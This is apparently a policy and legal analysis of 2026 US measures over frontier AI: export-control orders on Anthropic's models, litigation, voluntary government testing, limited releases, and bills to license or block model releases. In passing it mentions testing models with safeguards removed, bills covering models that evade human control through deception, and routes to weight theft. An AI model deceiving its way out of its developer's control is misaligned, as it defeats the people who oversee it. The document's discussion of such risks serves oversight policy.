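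No court has settled whether model weights get the same protection as code, and the cases help a developer less with weights. Bernstein wrote his program, and other mathematicians could read it and learn from it, whereas an optimisation algorithm produces weights, and specialists who study them understand only fragments. If courts protect code because people use it to communicate, that protection may not cover weights. A developer could answer that researchers share weights, much as they share data, to let others check and extend their results.

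API access raises a different free-speech question, because users receive answers in ordinary language. The clerk in London has a weak claim, since the Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Anthropic and its American customers do. The government would say that it was restricting a tool for attacking computers, not the expression of ideas. Under the approach in *Junger*, that argument might justify blocking answers that contain working attacks, but it is a poor justification for blocking summaries of contracts.

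The procedure also resembled what the judges in *Bernstein* condemned. Lutnick published no criteria for granting a licence and set no end date, and ECRA gives a refused applicant little access to the courts. These would be serious defects if a court found that the order restricted protected speech, but would matter much less otherwise.

Anthropic might have been able to argue that it had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, an argument that does not depend on speech. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that a company ordered to sell its wind farms on security grounds had that right. Anthropic, which says it received only verbal evidence of the bypass, negotiated instead of going to court over the letter.

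### Legion LegalTech sues

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It is an American company, but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would gain ground it could not recover.

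MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and accused the government of exceeding its authority under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. It also argues in its complaint that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which IEEPA protects. Lutnick had not invoked IEEPA, so this argument would matter mainly if the government relied on that act instead.

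Legion's larger problem is getting a court to consider the merits. ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that allows courts to overturn arbitrary decisions. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has gone beyond its powers altogether (*ultra vires*). In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the appeals court in Washington considered an *ultra vires* claim from a Chinese company that BIS had put on a trade blacklist. The judges required the company to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and found that it was unlikely to succeed.

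That test favours the government wherever the law is unclear. Under ordinary review, Legion could win by showing that its reading of "release" was better, but a merely doubtful reading by BIS may survive the *Changji Esquel* test. Legion's strongest argument is probably that no reading of "export" can cover an item that never leaves its server, and its second strongest is that the identification process was skipped.

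Commerce lifted the controls a week after the complaint. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to order, but a defendant cannot always end a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct, especially if it remains free to resume. Lutnick had not given up any of the power he claimed. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asking what would stop the government from treating "another company, like OpenAI" the same way. No ruling has been reported.

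### Three cases

**A foreign engineer can read the weights.** He is an Indian citizen without permanent residence who works for Anthropic in California. If weights are technology, opening the file is probably a release, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat his position as the clearest case for control. A password he never uses gives him only potential access, so Anthropic could comply by removing his access to the file while he kept his job. His nationality makes the government's case harder, because the law treats a release to him as an export to India, which is not one of the countries in the military-intelligence rule. Commerce would have to show either a risk of diversion through him or a valid interim control. Rozenshtein points out that if Commerce succeeded, Anthropic might lose some of the people who could repair the model's safeguards.

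Whether Commerce can treat a foreign subscriber's use of an Anthropic model as an export depends partly on where she is. If she is in Ohio on a tourist visa, Commerce must show a release of technology or source code, and a chat session reveals neither. If she is in London, it must show that Anthropic sent her something, which can only be the model's answers. The regulations provide some basis for requiring a licence for answers that teach her to attack a controlled system, but almost none for requiring one for every answer. She would still probably lose access the day Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence, because Anthropic faces criminal penalties if it misjudges the law and a court would need time to rule on the requirement.

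In the third case, an American developer is about to post a model's weights online. The weights are subject to the EAR while they sit unpublished on the developer's own servers, but section 734.7 removes them from the EAR once anyone can download them. A letter from Commerce that arrived before the upload would raise the question of whether the upload itself needs a licence. Commerce could argue that the developer is sending the weights to every country at once. The developer would answer that section 734.7 lists public posting as a way of publishing, so the same act that sends the weights abroad also frees them from control. BIS wrote a special rule to make posting encryption software an export, which suggests that posting is not normally one.

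BIS could close this gap by amending the regulation, as it did for firearm files, but this would raise the First Amendment question more directly than in the other two cases, because a developer who wants to release weights to the public would need an official's permission first. Until a court decides whether weights count as speech, neither side can be sure of winning.

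## Government testing before release: voluntary in law, and in practice

American officials had agreements to test unreleased AI models almost two years before they restricted Fable and Mythos. The agreements gave officials access to the models but no known power to stop a release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second testing scheme, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in a leading role, and ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of its newest models at the government's request.

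### What a testing agreement gives the government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

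Under these agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, so that evaluators can learn what the model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak or stolen the weights. Tests of the ordinary version would mainly show how reliably it refuses requests such as planning a cyberattack. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests.

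The government can test a model without holding its weights. The developer can run the model on its own servers and give the evaluators an account, much as it would for a paying customer. Testing in classified environments, which NIST's announcement says the agreements support, may be an exception. An evaluator whose questions draw on nuclear secrets can't type them into a company's ordinary service, so the model might have to run on a classified system that stores a copy of the weights. The announcement does not mention custody of the weights, so it does not specify who would control that copy or what would happen to it after the test.

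Little else about the terms is public. NIST lists information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes, which suggests that the developer decides what to fix. NIST mentions no power to delay a release, and no such clause has become public elsewhere. CAISI renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST does not explain what changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

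CAISI would be a weak gatekeeper in any case. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following Trump's instruction to agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

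### Executive Order 14409

Lennett recalls that some officials had publicly compared the plan that led to the June order to an "FDA for AI". The FDA must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. The White House meant to sign a version of the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Both the May draft and the final text disclaimed mandatory licensing. The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases.

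Section 3 of the White House order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability in cyber operations. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce has only a consultative role, through NIST, and the order does not name CAISI, which NIST had described a month earlier as industry's main government contact for testing. Because the process measures only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

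The NSA's process measures a dangerous ability directly, which makes it a better guide to the risk than the diffusion rule's compute threshold. But the NSA's threshold is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Partners often get a model before the public does, so access can start earlier than the 30 days before public release that many summaries describe. If a lab planned a partner preview for 1 October and a public launch for 1 November, officials could have the model from 1 September, two months before the public. According to EDUCAUSE, the draft's 90 days ran up to the public release, so the government may have given up less time than the change from 90 days to 30 suggests.

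The order also provides for officials and developers to choose the trusted partners together. These partners would get early access so they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

The order bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a licence, preclearance or permit requirement. But section 5 leaves agencies every power they already have by law, including Commerce's power to demand an export licence, which Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes the order as explicitly prohibiting mandatory licensing, which is broader than what the text does. Under section 5, the order also creates no enforceable right, so a developer could not sue under it if officials treated voluntary testing as mandatory.

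### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced on 3 August that it was ready. A White House official said talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not even say who had seen the document (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and no publication has been reported since.

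Just before the framework was completed, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions. Only the framework's text could settle the last question, because it might, for example, require developers who join to hold back a model until the government has finished testing it. Section 3 would not obviously forbid such a term, because a developer could avoid it by not joining.

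Agencies have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since developers could train their models to do well on published tasks and attackers could learn which abilities worry the agencies. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, including who decides, how long a review takes and what follows a bad result. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public.

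The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they do not depend on money from the developers. Agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, since no public criteria exist now.

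The Congressional Research Service expects developers who join the scheme to face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### OpenAI's limited release in June 2026

On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. It had already shown officials its plans and what the models could do. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first. OpenAI had told the government who they were and planned a general release "in the coming weeks".

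Press reports describe a larger role for the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer, and calls this the first American frontier launch under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff much the same, according to The Information (cited in TechSpot, 2026). The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had reportedly raised concerns. Officials hoped that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models.

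If OpenAI merely passed on a list of names, it was notifying the government. But if officials could strike out a name, OpenAI needed their consent before serving that customer. That would be close to state permission, except that no known rule obliged OpenAI to accept a refusal. The closest thing to a legal basis is the order's clause on choosing trusted partners, but it describes a collaboration, and the agencies had not yet finished the framework for putting it into effect.

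OpenAI launched the preview on the same day that Lutnick exempted a list of American institutions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Although no law required it to, OpenAI also served only a list of customers that officials had reportedly approved. A company missing from both lists could use neither model, and it would have made little difference to that company that only one of the developers was legally bound.

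### Keeping models from Britain's testers

In September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

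Export rules are meant to control this kind of transfer, but Commerce was not enforcing its control on weights, and the status of API access was disputed. Officials avoided both problems by asking the companies.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute twice within a month. Anthropic had been consulting the government on who could use Mythos since the June order, which makes this weaker evidence of pressure. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, quotes the company as saying it was coordinating with officials to reach more partners at home and abroad. It describes the companies as choosing between withholding models from Britain and displeasing the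 White House.

By contrast, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. That may still be consistent with the official's statement about "every new frontier model", since American agencies could have tested Astra first. Alternatively, the request may have come too late to affect Astra.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The reversal came less than three weeks after press coverage of the request. Both are known from press reports, and neither has a public text for a company's lawyers to review.

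### Declining a test, or releasing after a bad result

No American developer is publicly known to have refused a test by the American government. The closest documented case is Anthropic's dealings with AISI, in which the company seems to have withheld a model from one government to satisfy another.

The order lets developers decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that coverage would have gaps if major companies did so. There could already be gaps, since Meta was not among the five companies in CAISI's announced agreements as of May. Developers with federal contracts might still find it hard to refuse, as TechTarget (2026) suggests that taking part could become an unofficial requirement for businesses with such contracts.

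The order also lets a developer release a model after an adverse finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell if this had happened, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press reports that in August Congress started asking why. In the clearest known example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 soon after British and American evaluators warned about its abilities. If an American lab released a closed model after such a warning, BIS could respond with an is-informed letter, but the letter could cover only exports and foreign users.

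In the Fable case, a reportedly favourable test by Commerce agencies did not protect Anthropic from an order. A favourable test also does not prove that a model is safe. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss.

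### Releases and promises since September

Developers have not all followed the same public procedure since the framework was completed. Anthropic coordinated access to Mythos 5.1 with the government, while OpenAI let British evaluators test Astra before its launch. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for security specialists who carry out simulated attacks. OpenAI said the model had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

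Such a model seems an obvious candidate for the NSA's designation, but the report mentions no government test or approval. It describes only OpenAI's own measures, including stricter identity checks and more monitoring. Officials may have tested the model without announcing it. The launch also shows that a company may start with a few customers for its own reasons, so a limited release alone is not evidence of government pressure.

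On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document creates no legal duty, penalty or government certification and puts no agency in charge of compliance. None of the four commitments requires a company to get approval from the government or the auditor before releasing a model.

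The accord could still have some legal effect. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company for breaking a public promise. It also complains that the accord leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, adds that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle on problems, but he does not describe any power for them to stop a launch. He also observes that a developer needs more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models the centre will help create.

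Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change* reports that the group's work includes reviewing how companies report breaches and hacks. On 9 October the group said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Even if that duty is enforceable, it informs officials only after an incident and does not require developers to get their consent to release a model.

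### When a request works like a licence

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses that it creates an extensive process, including classified benchmarks and a review period that the government manages. The argument that developers need permission in practice depends on the June letter to Anthropic and on Kessler's later warning that BIS could also restrict the models of companies that avoid the testing process. Officials can delay a release by asking a developer to wait, even without the legal power to require it, if the developer would rather wait than risk such a letter.

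A fairly small risk of an order restricting its model could be enough to make a developer cooperate with government testing. Anthropic's restriction lasted 18 days, so a company that thought it had a one in ten chance of a similar order would expect to lose 1.8 days of service, compared with a wait of up to 30 days for testing. But the wait may delay the release by much less than 30 days, because a developer needs time for its own tests anyway. OpenAI says it spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in Sol's safeguards before the launch. An order also does more harm than a delay of the same length, because it cuts off customers who already rely on the model, and the company does not know when the order will end.

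Developers have no legal duty to submit a model for testing or wait for a result. The threat of an export letter does not fully replace such a duty, since a letter cannot stop a release to Americans and might not cover API access. But these limits matter most to a company that can afford to litigate while its product is offline, and Anthropic chose to negotiate in June.

The companies also have their own reasons to want government tests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in 2024, long before Commerce restricted a model by letter. Government experts know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a private company cannot easily find out. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. These reasons explain why a developer would give evaluators early access, but they explain less convincingly why it would let officials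 approve its customers. Industry's objection to the 90-day review also suggests that companies wanted the tests only as long as testing did not delay sales.

There is no public case in which officials refused to let an American company release a model under the testing scheme, or punished one for declining a test. This is the hardest objection to answer for those who see the scheme as a form of permission. They can reply that an effective threat makes refusals unnecessary, which may be true, but there would also be no such cases if officials had never objected to a release. The text of the framework would help settle the matter, as would evidence that officials had removed a customer from OpenAI's list. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

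The government does not require permission for frontier releases in general, but from what is known, in June 2026 it probably had something close to a veto over who could use GPT-5.6 during the preview. Informal control can leave a company with fewer protections than a licence requirement would. An applicant for an export licence normally gets a decision under a stated review policy and can appeal inside the Commerce Department, whereas a customer that officials kept off OpenAI's list would have had no published criteria and no decision to appeal.

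## Proposals to license the transfer or release of weights, and whether licences would work

Congress has not passed a law specifically for AI model weights. The 2025 diffusion rule and the June 2026 order to Anthropic both relied on the general export statute of 2018. Members of both parties have proposed more specific powers since 2024, and their proposals differ most in which actions would need government approval. A government can require a licence for copying weights to a server abroad, letting people abroad use the model over the internet, or launching the model at home, and it can license any of these without licensing the others.

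Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

### Sending weights abroad

In May 2024, four members of the House introduced the ENFORCE Act. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), they did so because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no clear authority over AI systems themselves, so an American company could sell its best system to China without applying for a licence.

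The *ENFORCE Act*, a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, would have let the President require Americans to get a Commerce Department licence before exporting a "covered artificial intelligence system", including its weights. The bill covered models that could automate cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction. It also covered models that someone could foreseeably modify to do these things, even if the developer had added safeguards. Commerce would have had a year to write a permanent definition of a covered system.

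The power would also have let officials require a licence for items that the export statute does not otherwise control, which might have included published weights. They could have required licences for Americans' services relating to a covered system, which arguably include running a model for a foreign customer. Another clause would have removed exports controlled under ECRA from the sanctions law's protection for "informational materials".

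The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* defended the bill by arguing that it imposed no new restriction and only confirmed that BIS's authority covered weights. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* countered that the definition was so broad that officials might restrict harmless products by mistake. The bill left the executive to decide whether to restrict anything, but that has been less reassuring since the June order to Anthropic, when Commerce used a general power to impose a worldwide restriction in one afternoon.

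The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315*, but it never became law. BIS still put weights on the control list in January 2025, under existing law.

Later that month Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a ban instead of a licence. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would prohibit the export of AI technology or intellectual property to China from 180 days after enactment. Violators would face the criminal and civil penalties of the export statute. The ban has no compute threshold or test of danger. It covers any technology that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, including hard drives and memory chips made for AI. The bill mentions licences only in the clause on civil penalties.

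Hawley's bill would also ban imports of Chinese AI technology, so an American who downloaded a Chinese model's weights might break the law. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warn in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that cutting ties so completely could damage American research. In July 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*.

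BIS could also require licences for weights again without new legislation by using the temporary 0Y521 category, which Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested on Mondaq. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so weights would probably be listed as 0E521, where E means technology. BIS can use the category for items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Exporting a listed item normally requires a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS reviews applications case by case. A listing expires after a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

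To write such an entry, BIS would have to publish a measure of dangerous ability, but the National Security Agency keeps its own threshold for cyber models classified. The entry would also leave open whether a customer who only sends prompts to a model receives an export.

Since the June order, lawmakers have introduced several export-control bills, but few concern models directly. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes four that a Republican and a Democratic senator presented in August 2026. The bills would call for a report on Chinese AI, extend the period for prosecuting violations, call for a review of Chinese companies' American affiliates, and let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists. None would require a licence for weights, though BIS would need such specialists if it had to judge what a model can do.

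### Using a model from abroad

The U.S. *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access. It defines the term as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under U.S. jurisdiction in another physical location. The commerce secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

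This would fill most of the gap in the legal case for the June order. If a frontier model legally counts as an item, the London clerk gains remote access to it by typing a question, and nobody has to show that she received any technology. The same is true of a French tourist in Ohio if the server is in Virginia, and of an Indian engineer in San Francisco who works on weights stored in another state. The definition does not cover an American in Berlin because she is not a foreign person, although the June letter may have covered her.

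The bill as passed would prohibit foreign entities from using controlled items remotely without a licence only if BIS writes a rule to that effect. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the prohibition as part of the bill itself. The bill does not mention AI models or chips, and its reach would depend on BIS's regulations.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale. By then BIS had restricted remote access to advanced chips by rule. Data centres need a licence if they supply computing power above a set level to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. The rule controls the hardware, so it doesn't require a licence for each use of a model.

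Two other bills deal with the misuse of remote access for distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none in April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have officials identify and publicly list the foreign entities responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The BLADE Act, which four senators introduced in August, is similar. Commerce would impose export controls on the listed entities and the Treasury would impose financial sanctions, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). In November, negotiators were considering language from the BLADE Act for the annual defence bill, Lau and colleagues report.

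Both distillation bills would punish those who copy a model after the fact, and would let American labs keep serving foreign customers without asking permission. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the House bill but objects that its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies on breaches of a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts, so a developer could influence what counts as an offence by rewriting them.

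### Release at home

Export law gives officials no authority over a model's launch for American customers. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making participation in government testing a condition of release. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have the Energy Department evaluate every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it also covers open-weight releases. There had been no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to a June 2026 entry in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

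The Senate's leaders on AI policy went further in private talks in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters account of a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how strong the blocking power should be. Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, will be in the minority from January.

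Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government a narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

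A licence would make a developer wait for officials to agree before releasing a model, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would let it release the model unless officials persuaded a judge to intervene. This would protect a company from another order like the one in June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. The reported terms don't make clear whether Commerce itself could still use an export-control letter.

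The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It would not require them to wait for consent. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The department could use that power only once a model was already dangerous, and a developer can't shut down copies of open weights that other people hold.

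### Two proposals, step by step

The Remote Access Security Act has advanced furthest in Congress. It would extend existing export law to remote access, and most of the procedure would come from that law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the most detailed published text on release.

| Step | Remote Access Security Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Remote use by a foreign person of an item whose use the commerce secretary considers a serious risk, once BIS has written a rule | Training with more than 10^26 operations; duties begin when the developer takes steps to start training |
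| Information handed over | What BIS asks of any applicant, chiefly the parties, the item and its intended use | On request, the code, training data, weights, and details of the architecture and training |
| Deadline | None in the bill; BIS rules generally allow 90 days before a case must go to the President | None for completing an evaluation |
| Grounds for refusal | Left to BIS | None |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, as well as fines | At least $1 million a day |
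| Appeal | Within Commerce, with little access to the courts | None stated |

If BIS used the remote-access power to require a licence for a named model in every foreign country, an American lab would need a licence to serve a hospital in Germany. Officials could identify the hospital, ask what it would do with the model and decide. They could not do this for millions of individual subscribers, so BIS would need a licence exception for ordinary users in friendly countries. The bill leaves that choice to BIS. It would require Commerce to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, including their likely effect on the economy, but the committees could not veto them. This duty might not apply to an is-informed letter, because it is not a regulation.

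The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require an American lab that trains a model above the threshold to join the programme and hand over what the Energy Department requests. The bill contains no safety criteria, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a model would have to meet such criteria before release. The bill prohibits release only if the developer fails to take part or withholds requested material, so a lab that cooperated fully could release a model that failed every test.

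The bill falls short of state permission as this reference defines it, because it states no ground on which officials could refuse a developer that complies. They might delay a release by asking for more material, since the bill does not limit their requests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the department would have no formal power to regulate developers, but calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme". A developer could probably challenge an abusive request in the ordinary courts, because the bill lacks the export statute's exemption from judicial review.

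The definition of release is also unclear. A developer deploys a model when it sells or provides access to the model "outside the custody of the developer". Sending weights to a customer clearly qualifies. A lab might argue that API access does not, because the model never leaves its servers. That reading would exclude the way most people use frontier models, and the sponsors probably did not intend it.

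The Energy Department would also send Congress recommendations within 360 days, including options for licensing and nationalisation. The evaluation programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department could propose replacing the 10^26 threshold, but only Congress could approve the change, whereas BIS can rewrite its control list without a vote in Congress.

### European and Chinese powers

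Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

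The Commission's power under Article 93 concerns access to the European market. A provider doesn't need the Commission's consent before a launch, and the Commission acts only when it sees a reason to. Suppose a French lab privately sends weights to a bank in Morocco without offering the model in Europe. The diffusion rule would have required an American licence for that transfer, but Article 93 would give the Commission no general power to approve it. If the lab launched the model in Europe, the Commission could act even if the weights never left a server in Paris.

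China has licensed technology exports for longer. Its catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export and others they may export only with a licence. In 2020 officials added several AI technologies to the group that needs a licence, including speech synthesis, interactive interfaces and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. A company must get preliminary approval before it negotiates seriously with a foreign buyer, and a licence once there is a contract.

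The Chinese system is closer to a transfer licence than the European one is, since the exporter needs consent in advance. But its control entries describe uses and methods, and do not set a compute threshold or list frontier model weights as a category. An official could try to apply the entry on interactive interfaces to a chatbot. Chinese labs have meanwhile published the weights of their strongest models.

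### Would a licence keep models from adversaries?

A licence requirement works best at preventing sales of weights. If a company wants to send its weights to a Chinese customer, officials can refuse, and a company that went ahead anyway would be taking a large criminal risk. It is harder to say how often this would matter. Anthropic and OpenAI already decline to offer their services in China, so the requirement would change little for them at present. It would matter more for a company that was short of money or willing to trust a partner with poor security.

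A lab could comply with a transfer licence and still lose its weights to an intruder or a dishonest employee. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. It set out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the best-equipped states, and concluded that developers would need to invest much more to reach the highest level.

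Security has improved since that study, at least at some labs. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections for its most capable models, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, but it did not claim they would stop the most capable states. Public evidence of theft is limited and often concerns secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. The case shows how much an insider can take, but the files were not model weights. In April John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, went further and said that China was "deliberately trying to steal AI models" (*Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*).

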